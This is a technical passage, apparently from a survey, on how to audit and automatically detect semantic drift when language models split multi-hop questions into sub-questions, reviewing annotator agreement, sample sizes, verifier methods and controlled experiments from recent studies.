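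The low kappa in the invented example reflects real disagreement, because the two raters never rejected the same decomposition. An audit should report raw agreement, kappa, and how many decompositions were rejected by both raters, by only one, and by neither. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a study of search systems that divide work among several agents, three authors labelled 104 pairs of search queries as the same or different. All three agreed on 101 pairs (97%), and Fleiss' kappa was 0.78. Readers would judge the difficulty of the task differently depending on which of these two figures they saw.

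Few studies report how well people agree on whether sub-questions preserve the meaning of a question. In DepthQA, the three annotators divided the splits among themselves, so their agreement cannot be measured. Ko and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.57 between people, but it concerns scores for 20 model answers. Zhang and colleagues' correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 in the picture study are between human reviewers and GPT-4V, so they do not measure agreement between people.

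The closest figures on annotator agreement come from related tasks. In the study of splitting answers into claims, three annotators judged five yes/no criteria. All three agreed on 74% to 93% of the items, depending on the criterion, with kappas from 0.5 to 0.88. In *SearchAtlas* (2026), an analysis of how agents search, two annotators reviewed lists of the constraints in 270 questions and agreed on 264 (97.8%). A language model had written those lists and a program had checked them, which probably made agreement easier than if each annotator had written the lists from scratch.

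When raters disagree, another person or a majority vote can decide. SearchAtlas sent disagreements to a panel of five. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025), which used decompositions to study how models work internally, had three experts judge every sub-question and counted one as invalid if at least two rejected it. It discarded a decomposition if any expert accepted fewer than 60% of its sub-questions. That threshold is too lenient for drift, because a single bad step can change the final answer and a five-step chain with two bad steps would still pass.

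If a program prepares the constraint lists, people should check its work before relying on it. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes an audit in which reviewers checked, among other things, whether an automatic evaluator preserved the conditions in requests when it split them up. They found discrepancies in 71% of the units they reviewed in the first round, about 46% in the second and about 4% in the third. These figures include mistakes in copying text and tracing errors, so they don't measure bad decomposition alone, but they show how unreliable a first version can be.

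### An audit of 120 decompositions

Madhwal and colleagues also tested whether a model could write its own decompositions. They had Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, decompose questions from their six datasets and checked 120 of the results by hand, 20 from each dataset. They counted a decomposition as valid if it was consistent with the original question and kept the intended multi-hop structure. Of the 120, 103 (85.8%) were valid, and an automatic comparison with the references gave broadly similar results.

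For the 120 items, the valid rate of 85.8% has a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 91%, using Wilson's method. The calculation assumes that the items are a random sample and that the raters' verdicts are correct. If the raters missed one in five of the bad decompositions, for example, the 17 they found would imply about 21 in total, and the valid rate would fall to about 82%.

The paper does not give the number of raters or their agreement, so readers cannot estimate how many verdicts were wrong. It also does not break the result down by dataset or say what was wrong with the 17 rejected decompositions. Some may have dropped a constraint, while others may have been faithful but organised differently from the intended plan, since the criterion mentions the intended structure. The 85.8% is therefore best read as a rough estimate of how often this model wrote a usable plan, and the remaining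 14.2% is not a measured rate of semantic drift. Both figures come from one 2024 model and from questions that the team had filtered to remove ambiguous cases. A newer model might do better, and unfiltered questions from users might be harder.

Twenty items per dataset would have been too few to compare the datasets anyway. If 17 of 20 were valid in one dataset, the 95% interval would run from about 64% to 95%.

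### How many decompositions to check

The number needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For an expected valid share p and a margin of error d, a common approximation is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

If about 85% of the decompositions are valid, an audit needs roughly 50 items for a margin of error of 10 percentage points, 200 for 5 points and 550 for 3 points. The items should be a random sample of all the system's decompositions. Sampling only cases with wrong final answers would help find bugs, but it would usually overstate how common drift is and miss drifted decompositions that still ended in a correct answer.

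Comparing two decomposers takes a larger sample than checking one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between validity rates of 85% and 90%, an audit needs about 680 decompositions from each decomposer if they split different questions. It usually needs fewer if both split the same questions, because question difficulty then affects both equally.

Adding items doesn't correct for a rater's consistent habits, such as always accepting a sub-question that omits a date. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined the balance between items and raters and found that accounting for such habits raised the number of raters needed. On a dataset of toxicity ratings, the best number per item rose from 9 to 20. Judging toxicity is far more subjective than checking whether a sub-question omits a date, so an audit of decompositions should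 need fewer raters. Two raters per item, with a third for disagreements, is a reasonable start, and low agreement is a sign to clarify the instructions before adding items.

The rarer a kind of drift is, the more decompositions an audit needs to include to find it. If a decomposer reverses a relation in 2% of its decompositions, an audit of 120 has about a 9% chance of containing no example. An audit needs about 150 to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

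## Checking a decomposition automatically

A person can check a few hundred decompositions, but a busy system may write thousands in a day. A program or a second model can check them all. No automatic check tests faithfulness directly, because that would require knowing the correct answers in every possible world. Each check instead measures a proxy, such as shared words or agreement with a reference, and misses drift that doesn't change the proxy.

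### Counting words

The check that takes the least compute uses no language model. Khot and colleagues' filter for training data measures a decomposition's share of new words and its share of uncovered words, which are words from the original question that it leaves out. The filter rejects the decomposition if either share reaches 0.3, if the two add up to 0.4 or more, or if a sub-answer goes unused. Words from earlier answers, such as "Adrian Smith" and "Chicago" in the Burj Khalifa chain, do not count as new.

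The Burj Khalifa question has five content words (population, birthplace, Burj, Khalifa and architect), so each changed word moves a score by 0.2. None of the chains below leaves an answer unused.

| Wording of the chain | New | Uncovered | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps "architect" and "birthplace" | 0 | 0 | 0 | Kept |
| "Born" instead of "birthplace" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Rejected |
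| "Engineer" instead of "architect" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Rejected |
| "Chief structural engineer" and "born" | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | Rejected |

The faithful chain with "born" and the drifted chain with "engineer" get the same score, so no cut-off can separate them. A changed word also affects the score less in longer questions. If the question had ten content words, replacing "architect" with "engineer" would add only 0.1 to each share, and the filter would keep the drifted chain.

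The filter may miss a reversed relation. Suppose the question is "What is the birthplace of Plato's teacher?" and the decomposer writes "Plato was the teacher of whom?" followed by "What is the birthplace of #1?" These sub-questions include every content word from the original question and add no new ones, so the filter keeps them, even though they lead to Aristotle's birthplace instead of Socrates's.

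Khot and colleagues also used the new-word count to choose between candidate decompositions while their system answered questions. Adding a trained classifier raised F1, a score for word overlap with the correct answer, from 57.5 to 61.8 on HotpotQA. On DROP, a set of questions that often need arithmetic, F1 rose from 80.5 to 87.9. The gain was largest on DROP's comparison questions, where F1 rose from 58.3 to 81.0.

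But the team trained the classifier on chains labelled by whether they had led to a correct answer, so it could learn to favour an unfaithful chain that happened to reach one. It also rated the correct decomposition too low in 5 of the 30 DROP failures the team examined.

A related method is to count the words in a search query by where they came from. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search the web and write long reports. For each word in a query, they checked whether it had first appeared in the user's question, an earlier query, a retrieved document, or none of these. When they removed details from users' questions, the share of words with no earlier source rose in most comparisons, which suggests that the agents were filling the gaps from memory.

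On the drifted Burj Khalifa chain, this count would flag "engineer" in the first query. It might also flag the harmless "born". If the agent had already read a page about the tower that named both men, "engineer" would have a source and the count would not flag it.

### Measuring distance with embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar content usually get similar vectors. The usual distance between two texts with vectors u and v is 1 − cos(u, v), which is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction. This distance should handle "born" and "birthplace" better than word counting does, because the two words are close in meaning.

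Drift often keeps a sub-question's subject and changes a role, a date or the direction of a relation, and embedding distance is likely to register little of such a change. For example, "Who is the architect of the Burj Khalifa?" and "Who is the structural engineer of the Burj Khalifa?" have close embeddings, since both ask for a person who helped design the same building. Anyone planning to use embedding distance should try it on a few such pairs before choosing a cut-off.

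A strict cut-off would instead reject some faithful sub-questions. "What is the population of Chicago?" is a faithful third step, but it mentions neither the tower nor the architect, so it may well be further from the original question than the drifted first step.

Wen and colleagues report a score called query drift, which is easy to misread. For a search with m queries, it is

query drift = 1 − cos(v₁, vₘ)

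where v₁ and vₘ are the vectors of the first and last search queries. The user's question is not in the formula. The score therefore measures how far the search has moved, and cannot show how far it is from what the user needed. Both Burj Khalifa chains start with a tower and end with the population of a town, so they would probably get similar scores. An agent that misread the question at the start and then repeated the same search would score close to zero.

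Wen and colleagues used the score to describe how widely agents search, and it suits that purpose. They found that the score rose when users' questions lacked detail.

### Matching a reference decomposition

If a test set includes reference decompositions, an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) can compare them with the decomposer's. Madhwal and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for this. The judge reads the question and both decompositions, then counts how many reference steps call for the same information as some step in the model's decomposition. Precision is the share of the model's steps that match, and recall is the share of reference steps that the model covers. Their harmonic mean is also called F1, but it is separate from the F1 used to score answers.

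The decompositions written by Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.841 for precision, 0.869 for recall and 0.854 for F1, averaged over six datasets. They had about 8% more steps than the references.

These scores are a poor measure of how much damage a mismatch does. If the drifted Burj Khalifa chain has placeholders instead of names, two of its three steps match the reference, so it scores 0.67 on all three measures even though its final answer is wrong. A faithful plan can also lose points. The reference for the northernmost-capital question stops at a city when it should return a country, so adding the missing step would lower a decomposer's precision to 0.75.

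The judge's instructions also allow "minor scope differences" between steps. This is sensible for paraphrases, but a dropped constraint can look like a minor difference in scope. For example, "When did Killgrew marry?" leaves out Catherine but is nearly the same question as "When did Killgrew marry Catherine?"

Madhwal and colleagues' prompt includes a better question for detecting drift, which is whether the two decompositions would lead to the same final answer. The judge answers yes or no. This test is close to the definition of faithfulness, provided the reference is faithful, and the drifted Burj Khalifa chain should fail it.

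The F1 of 0.854 is calculated over steps, so it isn't directly comparable with the 85.8% of whole decompositions that the team accepted in its manual audit. If every reference step had an independent 0.869 chance of a match, only about 66% of three-step plans would match completely, far fewer than the reviewers accepted. Either the mismatches were concentrated in a few bad plans, or the reviewers accepted plans that the judge had marked down. Madhwal and colleagues consider the second possibility realistic. They warn that matching may give too little credit to valid paraphrases and small differences in structure, and they regard the manual audit as the better guide to whether a plan is usable.

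### Judging every step

Ling and colleagues turned their two types of drift, frame shift and anchor shift, into rates. For frame shift, GPT-4o receives the original question, one step of the reference and the system's step in the same position. It decides whether the two steps ask for the same thing about the same entity. The frame shift rate is

FSR = steps that do not match / steps in the reference

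A step that the system never wrote counts as a mismatch, and the judge ignores any steps beyond the length of the reference.

The anchor shift rate, a simpler measure, is the share of steps in which the main entity named in the sub-question is missing from the text that the search returned. A lightweight program or model picks out the entity, and a program looks for its name, or a known alias, in that text.

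The team calculated both rates on MuSiQue for four methods. In chain-of-thought, the model reasons in writing before it answers. CoRAG retrieves text repeatedly as it works, ReAgent uses several agents that can undo a step, and THOR is the team's own system.

| Measure and number of hops | Chain-of-thought | CoRAG | ReAgent | THOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame shift, 2 hops | 6.7% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
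| Frame shift, 3 hops | 16.4% | 18.2% | 12.1% | 9.8% |
| Frame shift, 4 hops | 29.2% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Anchor shift, 2 hops | 21.4% | 17.0% | 19.5% | 7.1% |
| Anchor shift, 3 hops | 17.4% | 19.7% | 12.1% | 8.3% |
| Anchor shift, 4 hops | 25.9% | 20.7% | 21.2% | 10.4% |

Frame shift rises steeply with the number of hops in all four methods. The rates are per step, so they do not give the share of questions affected. For chain-of-thought at four hops, the 29.2% rate could mean that 29.2% of the questions went wrong at every step, or that every question had at least one bad step. Ling and colleagues also define Drift@1, the average position of the first mismatch, which helps show whether a system goes wrong early or late.

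Some of the rise may come from the scoring. The judge compares steps by position, and its instructions list a swapped order as a mismatch. This doesn't affect two-step chains, which have only one possible order, but longer questions can branch, so their steps may have several valid orders. In the MuSiQue question about Germans in a former colony, a system that looked up the continent and the colonial ruler in the opposite order to the reference would have two of its four steps marked wrong, even though they are faithful. The scoring also penalizes valid plans with fewer steps than the reference. If the five-step version of Wolfson and colleagues' flight request were the reference, the equally valid three-step version would have a frame shift rate of at least 40%.

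The judge may also count an early mistake several times. Once William Baker's name is in the drifted chain, the judge can also reject "Where was William Baker born?" and "What is the population of Fulton?", because they concern the wrong person and the wrong town. One wrong role then gives a frame shift rate of 100%. If the judge were given placeholders instead of names, the rate would be 33%.

Repeated counting can't explain the whole increase, though. Suppose each step has a 4.5% chance of a new error and every error spoils all the later steps. The expected rate is then 6.7% at two hops, which matches the reported rate for chain-of-thought, but only 8.8% at three hops and 10.8% at four. The reported rates at three and four hops are much higher, so either longer questions must be harder in some other way, or more valid alternatives must be counted as errors because they differ from the reference.

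ReAgent's rates are identical on both measures, 12.1% at three hops and 21.2% at four, although one measure uses a judge to compare questions and the other searches for names. A copying error seems more likely than a coincidence, so the figures need checking. If the error is in the anchor figures, chain-of-thought is the only method in the table whose anchor shift clearly fell between two and three hops.

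The paper also gives overall chain-of-thought rates of 22.6% for frame shift and 20.3% for anchor shift on the same dataset, but no single mix of two-, three- and four-hop steps produces both averages from the rates in the table. The team may have used different samples or counted steps differently. The upward trend in frame shift is probably real, but small differences between methods don't deserve much weight.

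The LLM judge agreed with two human annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. All three labelled the same 300 steps. The annotators agreed on 95.7% of them (kappa 0.90), and the judge agreed with one annotator on about 96% (kappa 0.91) and with the other on about 94% (kappa 0.88). About 30% of the steps were mismatches, so the high agreement isn't explained by nearly every step being a match. But the annotators were also comparing steps with the reference, so their agreement with the judge shows that GPT-4o can apply the rule, but not how often the rule rejects a good plan.

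The anchor check has a larger gap, because it takes the entity from the system's own sub-question. For example, the second step of the *Hobbit* chain passes because the retrieved pages mention Peter Jackson. The drifted Burj Khalifa chain would also have an anchor shift rate of zero if its searches worked. But a sound sub-question about Adrian Smith would count as shifted if the search returned nothing about him. The rate is a better measure of retrieval than of whether the system has the right entity.

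Wen and colleagues' experiment shows why evidence checks can't replace a comparison with the user's question. After they removed details from the questions, the agents' reports answered a different or broader question and met fewer of the original requirements. Yet for the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the share of cited documents that supported the claims did not change significantly.

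### Verifying a split before answering it

A check is more useful if it runs before the solver starts working on a bad plan. *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) builds one into a system that splits any question it can't answer from the retrieved text into two parts. The first part finds a bridge entity and the second uses it. If the system can't answer one of the parts, it can split that part again.

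A step called the coverage verifier checks each split by prompting a model to recombine the two parts and decide whether they are equivalent to the parent question. The parts must not add, omit or reorder any important constraint. If they fail, the model rewrites them once. If the new pair is still inconsistent, the system stops splitting that part of the question.

For the drifted Burj Khalifa chain, the parts might be "Who was the chief structural engineer of the Burj Khalifa?" and "What is the population of that person's birthplace?" Combined, they form a question about the population of the chief structural engineer's birthplace. The model only has to detect that the parent question refers to an architect instead. This check needs no reference decomposition, so it can accept any faithful split.

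If every split preserves the meaning of its parent, the final set of sub-questions preserves the meaning of the original. One missed error breaks this guarantee, because the drifted part becomes the parent for the next split. Comparing each split with the user's question as well would give the verifier another chance to catch the error. Kim and colleagues' formal description includes both the parent and the user's question, but their printed prompt has a place for only one, so anyone adapting it would need to add the other.

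The verifier repaired 18.8% of the triggered decompositions on HotpotQA, 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA (another set of Wikipedia questions) and 14.8% on MuSiQue. Nobody reports checking whether each repair was necessary or correct, so these percentages are not measured drift rates. The verifier also missed some bad sub-questions. Kim and colleagues examined 100 cases in which the system had judged a query unanswerable from the retrieved text, and 10 involved malformed sub-questions.

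They also ran the system without the verifier on MuSiQue:

| Questions | F1 with verifier | F1 without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.2 | 56.5 | 0.7 |
| 2 hops | 64.3 | 63.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 hops | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 hops | 39.2 | 38.2 | 1.0 |

The benefit grows with the number of hops, as expected if early errors spread, but the differences are tiny. On 1,000 questions, 0.7 points is equivalent to seven more answers changing from completely wrong to completely right. Kim and colleagues give no confidence interval for this comparison, and a difference this small could be due to chance.

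Repairs may help the questions that receive them even though the average effect is small. The system split 45.2% of MuSiQue questions, so if it repaired 14.8% of those, only about 7% of all questions received a repair. Spread over that group, the overall gain of 0.7 points is roughly 10 points per repaired question.

The verifier may also seem less useful than it is because the rest of the system can correct some drift. When a drifted sub-question has no answer in the retrieved text, as sometimes happens, the system can try another split, and the final step sees the original question again. Kim and colleagues tried three different first splits and took a majority vote among the resulting answers. This raised the share of exactly correct answers from 37.4% to 39.0%, at 2.6 times the cost. They conclude that early decomposition errors rarely affect the final answer. The same result could occur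 if the three splits tended to share an error, since voting can't remove a mistake that most of the candidates make.

### Checking steps against a list of restrictions

Long research tasks rarely have a reference decomposition, and an agent may write dozens of search queries rather than two sub-questions. In January 2026, *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* instead extracted the restrictions from the user's query and checked the agent's research steps against them. Reviewers found many discrepancies in their first audit of that evaluator, which is a reason to be careful with the extraction step. If the evaluator misses a restriction in the query, it will not detect when the agent ignores it.

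For the Burj Khalifa question, the list would contain the building, the role of architect, the birthplace and the population. The drifted chain covers everything except the role. Unlike matching by position and counting words, this check gives the same result whatever the order of the steps or their wording, as long as the model comparing the wording recognises "born" as "birthplace".

A list of the user's conditions can still omit the connections between them. For the question about actors who won an Oscar for a film they had directed, the list needs an entry such as "the film they directed is the film they won for". Restrictions that the agent has added need a separate check, because even a complete list of the user's conditions will not reveal them.

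Wen and colleagues removed three kinds of detail from users' questions: scope (such as a period or place), technical terms, and preferences about the answer. Removing scope or technical terms substantially lowered report quality for most agents and test sets. Removing preferences had a smaller effect, often too small to be statistically significant. If checking every restriction is impractical, scope and technical terms should come first.

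### Models that grade their own sub-questions

Using the same model to write and judge sub-questions is convenient, but the same misunderstanding can affect both steps. A model that treats "architect" and "structural engineer" as interchangeable for a skyscraper may write the wrong sub-question and then approve it.

The available evidence suggests that self-checking helps somewhat. THOR's checker runs on the same model as the rest of the system. It tests whether the retrieved text mentions the right entity and supports the answer, and whether the answer is of the right type. When Ling and colleagues removed the checker, frame shift at four hops rose from 15.3% to 20.7%, and anchor shift rose from 10.4% to 17.8%. GPT-4o judged the frame shifts, while THOR ran on GPT-3.5, so the improvement in frame shift isn't just the result of a model rating its own output too favorably. Because the checker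 also triggers repairs, the comparison doesn't separate how well it detects errors from how well the system fixes them.

Models are less reliable when simply asked whether they are sure. Madhwal and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B this about its own direct answers on Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions, and it caught only 37% of the wrong ones. Although they tested answers rather than sub-questions, the result is a reason to give a model something specific to compare, such as two questions side by side, instead of asking for its confidence.

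Neither experiment compares a model's grades for its own sub-questions with its grades for another model's, so the size of any bias is unknown. A builder can measure it by having two models each write decompositions and grade both sets, and having people check a sample of the grades. The models in these tests are also well behind current models, which may be better at both writing and judging sub-questions.

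### Choosing a check

The usefulness of a check depends partly on how common drift is. Suppose a judge catches 90% of drifted decompositions and wrongly flags 5% of faithful ones. If 15% of the decompositions have drifted, about three in four of its flags are correct. If only 2% have drifted, about three in four are false alarms. Automatic repair could then do more harm than good, because most of the decompositions it rewrites were already faithful.

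The same two error rates make it possible to estimate how common drift is from the share of decompositions that the judge flags:

estimated drift = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

If the judge above flags 18% of a system's decompositions, the estimated drift rate is (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 15%. People have to estimate the judge's two error rates by checking a random sample that includes both decompositions it passed and ones it flagged.

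Word counting is often good enough for cleaning a large set of training examples. It takes very little compute, and discarding a faithful example does little harm when there are plenty more. It is a poor choice for blocking plans in a live system because it would reject ordinary paraphrases. Embedding distance can find sub-questions that have drifted to another subject, but it should not be the only check where roles, dates or directions matter.

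Reference matching suits a fixed test set, especially for comparing versions of the same decomposer. The judge should assess the whole plan as well as its steps, and a person should check a sample of rejected plans to see how many were valid alternatives. Frame shift rates are worth adding when the builder needs to know where in a chain problems start.

A coverage verifier is the most direct option for a live system that splits questions into a few parts, and the case for it is strongest on questions with three or more hops. A list of restrictions is better for long research tasks, where the agent keeps writing new queries. A system can also compare a direct answer with the decomposed one, but the two may differ only because a sub-answer was wrong. Another option is to rebuild the original question from the agent's steps, which An and colleagues use as a training reward. When a mistake would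 have serious consequences, a separate model should run the check, and a person should review the decompositions it flags and a random sample of those it passes.

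## Telling drift apart from wrong sub-answers

Suppose a system wrongly answers that the birthplace of the Burj Khalifa's architect has 12,000 people. The decomposer may have written a sub-question about the structural engineer, or it may have written one about the architect and the solver may have given the wrong town. In a single case, a reader can usually tell which happened by checking the steps. Over hundreds of questions, it's easier to run an experiment to measure how many wrong answers each kind of error causes.

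The builder replaces the model's decompositions with ones that people have verified, and has the same solver answer the sub-questions. If the verified decompositions are faithful, any answer that is still wrong comes from a mistake in answering the sub-questions or combining the results.

Madhwal and colleagues ran this control on nine models and 1,433 questions from six datasets. The models could not search, so a wrong sub-answer points to a failure of memory or reasoning and not of retrieval. Each model answered in three ways: directly, with the whole verified plan in one prompt, and one sub-question at a time. Averaging their accuracy figures over the six datasets, with equal weight for each, gives these results:

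| Model | Direct | Whole plan | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 16.9% | 26.8% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | 31.7% | 35.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 31.9% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.3% | 36.2% | 33.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.1% | 43.1% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | 51.7% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | 62.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

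With the whole plan, all six open models gained 10 to 12 points. The two strongest models gained less than one point, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost three. These are averages, and the results varied widely between datasets. Qwen2.5 72B gained 26.8 points on Bamboogle's two-step questions but only 1.2 on HotpotQA. GPT-5.1's largest loss was 7.8 points on MuSiQue, when it answered one step at a time.

Decomposition may not explain all of the open models' gains. The direct prompt asked for only the answer, while the whole-plan prompt included worked examples and had the model write out every intermediate answer. Writing out steps can help a lot by itself. In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy on four-step questions rose from 42.2% to 60.8% when they told it to think step by step, with no decomposition supplied.

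Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models gain so little because they already work through the steps internally. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) points to a related explanation. It attributes the benefit of reasoning before answering mainly to better recall of facts, and a good plan won't supply a fact the model lacks. It found no evidence that such reasoning helps more on complex questions than on simple ones, but it included few complex questions and could have missed a moderate difference.

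### Losing accuracy without drift

The plans in these tests were verified, so drift can't explain why the strongest models did worse answering step by step than answering directly. Faithful sub-questions can be harder for a model to answer than the original question. When Madhwal and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for the tallest building in the state where Yosemite is, it correctly named the Wilshire Grand Center. When it worked through the sub-questions, it identified California but then named Salesforce Tower, which is the shorter of the two only if the Wilshire Grand's spire is counted. They suggest that a model sometimes reaches a correct direct answer by a shortcut, without being able to recall the intermediate facts.

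Another cause is that later steps aren't given the original question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023) compared ways of answering decomposed questions, but they changed both the structure of the calls and the information each call received. In *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), Bu, Peng and colleagues separated the two by keeping the model, stages and instructions fixed and varying only whether each stage received the original problem.

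The largest effect in the main tests was on Gemma 3 12B, which worked through maths problems in four stages. It solved 15.0% of the problems when each stage received only the previous stage's output, 55.5% when every stage also received the problem, and 79.5% in a single call. Some of the gap between 15.0% and 55.5% resembles drift, because the first stage listed the quantities and what the problem asked for, and such a list can leave out how the quantities are related. The remaining 24 points between the staged version and the single call are harder to blame on missing information, because every stage had received the full problem.

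Newer models have the same weakness. The three newest models that Bu and colleagues tested lost 37.0, 22.5 and 10.0 points on the same problems when the later stages were not given the original problem. All the models they tested had 24 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to much larger ones. No one seems to have published a repeat of Madhwal and colleagues' experiment with the strongest models of late 2026.

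### Errors at each step

Omanic shows in more detail where answering fails. It has 967 four-step questions, each with sub-questions and answers that human annotators checked. One asks which political party in the country of the author of *Candida* was founded *n* years before 1968, where *n* is the number of three-person committees that can be formed from seven candidates. The answers to its sub-questions are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and finally Fine Gael.

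Gu and colleagues gave the models the correct answers to earlier steps and measured their accuracy on each step. GPT-5.4, answering without written reasoning, got 85% to 87% of the first three steps right but only 66% of the fourth. With step-by-step reasoning, it scored 93% to 96% on the first three and 80% on the fourth. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite showed the same drop.

Neither drift nor an earlier mistake can explain that drop, because people had checked the sub-questions and the models had the right earlier answers. When the models had to use their own earlier answers, the average error rate on the fourth step rose only from 28.3% to 33.0%. The last step may be harder because it involves more work. In the *Candida* question, people had checked the last step as a single step, but it requires the model to subtract 35 from 1968 and then find the party founded in 1933.

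A model may answer every sub-question correctly and still get the original question wrong. On questions where the models had answered all four sub-questions correctly, they got the original right only about 60% of the time when answering directly. Step-by-step reasoning raised that figure by 21.9 points. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so some of the correct sub-answers were probably lucky guesses, and the true gap between knowing the sub-answers and answering the original may be smaller.

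### A test with four conditions

A builder can measure these losses in their own system by running the same questions under four conditions. The accuracies in this table are invented, for a set of 200 questions:

| Condition | What the solver receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The original question | 61% |
| Model-written split | The decomposer's sub-questions | 58% |
| Verified split | Sub-questions that people have checked | 64% |
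| Verified split with correct sub-answers | The checked sub-questions and the correct earlier answers | 85% |

The verified split beats the direct answer by 3 points, so splitting can help this solver, even though the first two rows alone suggest that decomposition hurts. The decomposer's own splits lower the solver's score by 6 points. Wrong earlier sub-answers lower it by 21 points, so they are the better target for improvement. The remaining 15 points are lost in the last step, in recombination, or through mistakes in the reference answers.

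The last sub-answer in a chain is also the final answer, so the builder has to withhold it in the fourth condition. Comparison questions don't require this, because the solver still has to compare the looked-up facts after receiving all of them.

All four conditions need the same solver, search tool, answer format and opportunity to reason. Otherwise the test may measure differences in those instead of drift. On Omanic, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's multiple-choice accuracy from 55.4% to 73.1%, but its exact-match score on open-ended answers fell from 20.7% to 14.8%. Gu and colleagues found that the final answers were often within long responses from which the scoring program couldn't extract them.

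Comparing results question by question also helps. A 6-point difference on 200 questions could mean that the verified split corrected 20 wrong answers and made 8 correct answers wrong. An exact sign test on those 28 changes gives a p-value of about 0.04, which is modest evidence of a real difference. Running one condition twice shows how many answers change by chance.

The 20 rescued questions are the ones to read for drift. In some, the model-written split will be faithful but clumsy, and in others the verified split may have had an unfair advantage. *DSABench* (2026), a test of agents that search several databases, found that some of its reference sub-questions contained constraints missing from the user's request. The advantage of using them therefore came partly from extra information.

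### What partial versions have found

In *SciTaRC*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran the first three conditions on 371 questions about tables in scientific papers. Their plans are more like short programs than lists of questions, with instructions to select values, calculate and repeat.

| Model | Direct | Model's own plan | Human-written plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 21.3% | 23.2% | 27.5% |
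| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 41.5% | 36.1% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 44.7% | 34.8% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3 80B | 49.3% | 41.8% | 49.1% |

Replacing the models' own plans with human-written ones raised accuracy by 4 to 11 points, so poor planning was hurting accuracy. But for the two Qwen3 models, the human plans only returned accuracy to about its level without a plan. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the human plan corrected the answers to about 12% of questions but raised accuracy by only 4.3 points, so about 8% of questions must have changed from right to wrong.

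This experiment also shows why reading failures and labelling their causes is a poor substitute for such a test. Wang and colleagues labelled 98 wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3.2 and attributed 73% to misunderstanding the question. A correct plan should remove many such misunderstandings, yet it never raised the accuracy of the four models in the table by more than 6.2 points over answering directly. The models differ, which may explain some of the gap, but the labels also record only the first serious mistake, and fixing it can expose another. *PRISM* (2025), by contrast, attributes only 8% of errors to decomposition, but its system includes an agent that can recover evidence the sub-questions missed, so the low figure may be due as much to that recovery step as to the decomposer.

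The balance also depends on the data. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from a shop's records, supplying one correct ingredient at a time. These are the results for its hardest questions:

| What the system received | Database tables | Text documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.1% | 22.1% |
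| Correct plan | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| Correct intermediate answers | 50.2% | 43.3% |
| Correct evidence for every step | 98.3% | 97.1% |

Planning was the larger problem for tables. The correct plan hardly helped with text because the system still couldn't find the right passages. On easier text questions, the correct plan lowered accuracy from 40.0% to 32.9%.

Models can give wrong answers even when they have the correct evidence. On *MoNaCo* (2025), whose questions draw on an average of 43 Wikipedia pages each, the models tested reached an F1 of only 58.7 with all the correct evidence in the prompt. The dataset is useful for building the verified conditions because its 1,315 questions come with human-written decompositions and intermediate answers.

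A builder without verified splits can keep the solver fixed and change the decomposer. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) did this with a question about Hugh Montgomerie's paternal grandmother. DeepSeek-V4-Flash asked for his father and then for the father's mother, and a small solver found the right answer. The much smaller Qwen3 1.7B misread "paternal" and asked for his mother first, and the same solver failed. Because only the decomposer changed, the misreading caused the failure. Over many questions, this comparison shows whether a better decomposer would help, but not how far either decomposer's sub-questions are from a faithful split.

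### Disagreement as a warning sign

A live system has no verified answers to check its own against, but it can answer each question both directly and through sub-questions. Madhwal and colleagues propose that it reply "I don't know" when the two answers differ, a method they call disagreement-based abstention. An LLM judge decides whether the answers mean the same thing.

They measured how well disagreement detects wrong direct answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the method flagged. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1 with the whole verified plan. Its last column, calculated from the error rates, shows the F1 from flagging every answer.

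| Dataset | Direct answers wrong | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 if all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 15% | 86% | 63% | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| FRAMES | 28% | 66% | 52% | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Mintaka | 14% | 68% | 32% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| MuSiQue | 46% | 75% | 59% | 0.66 | 0.63 |

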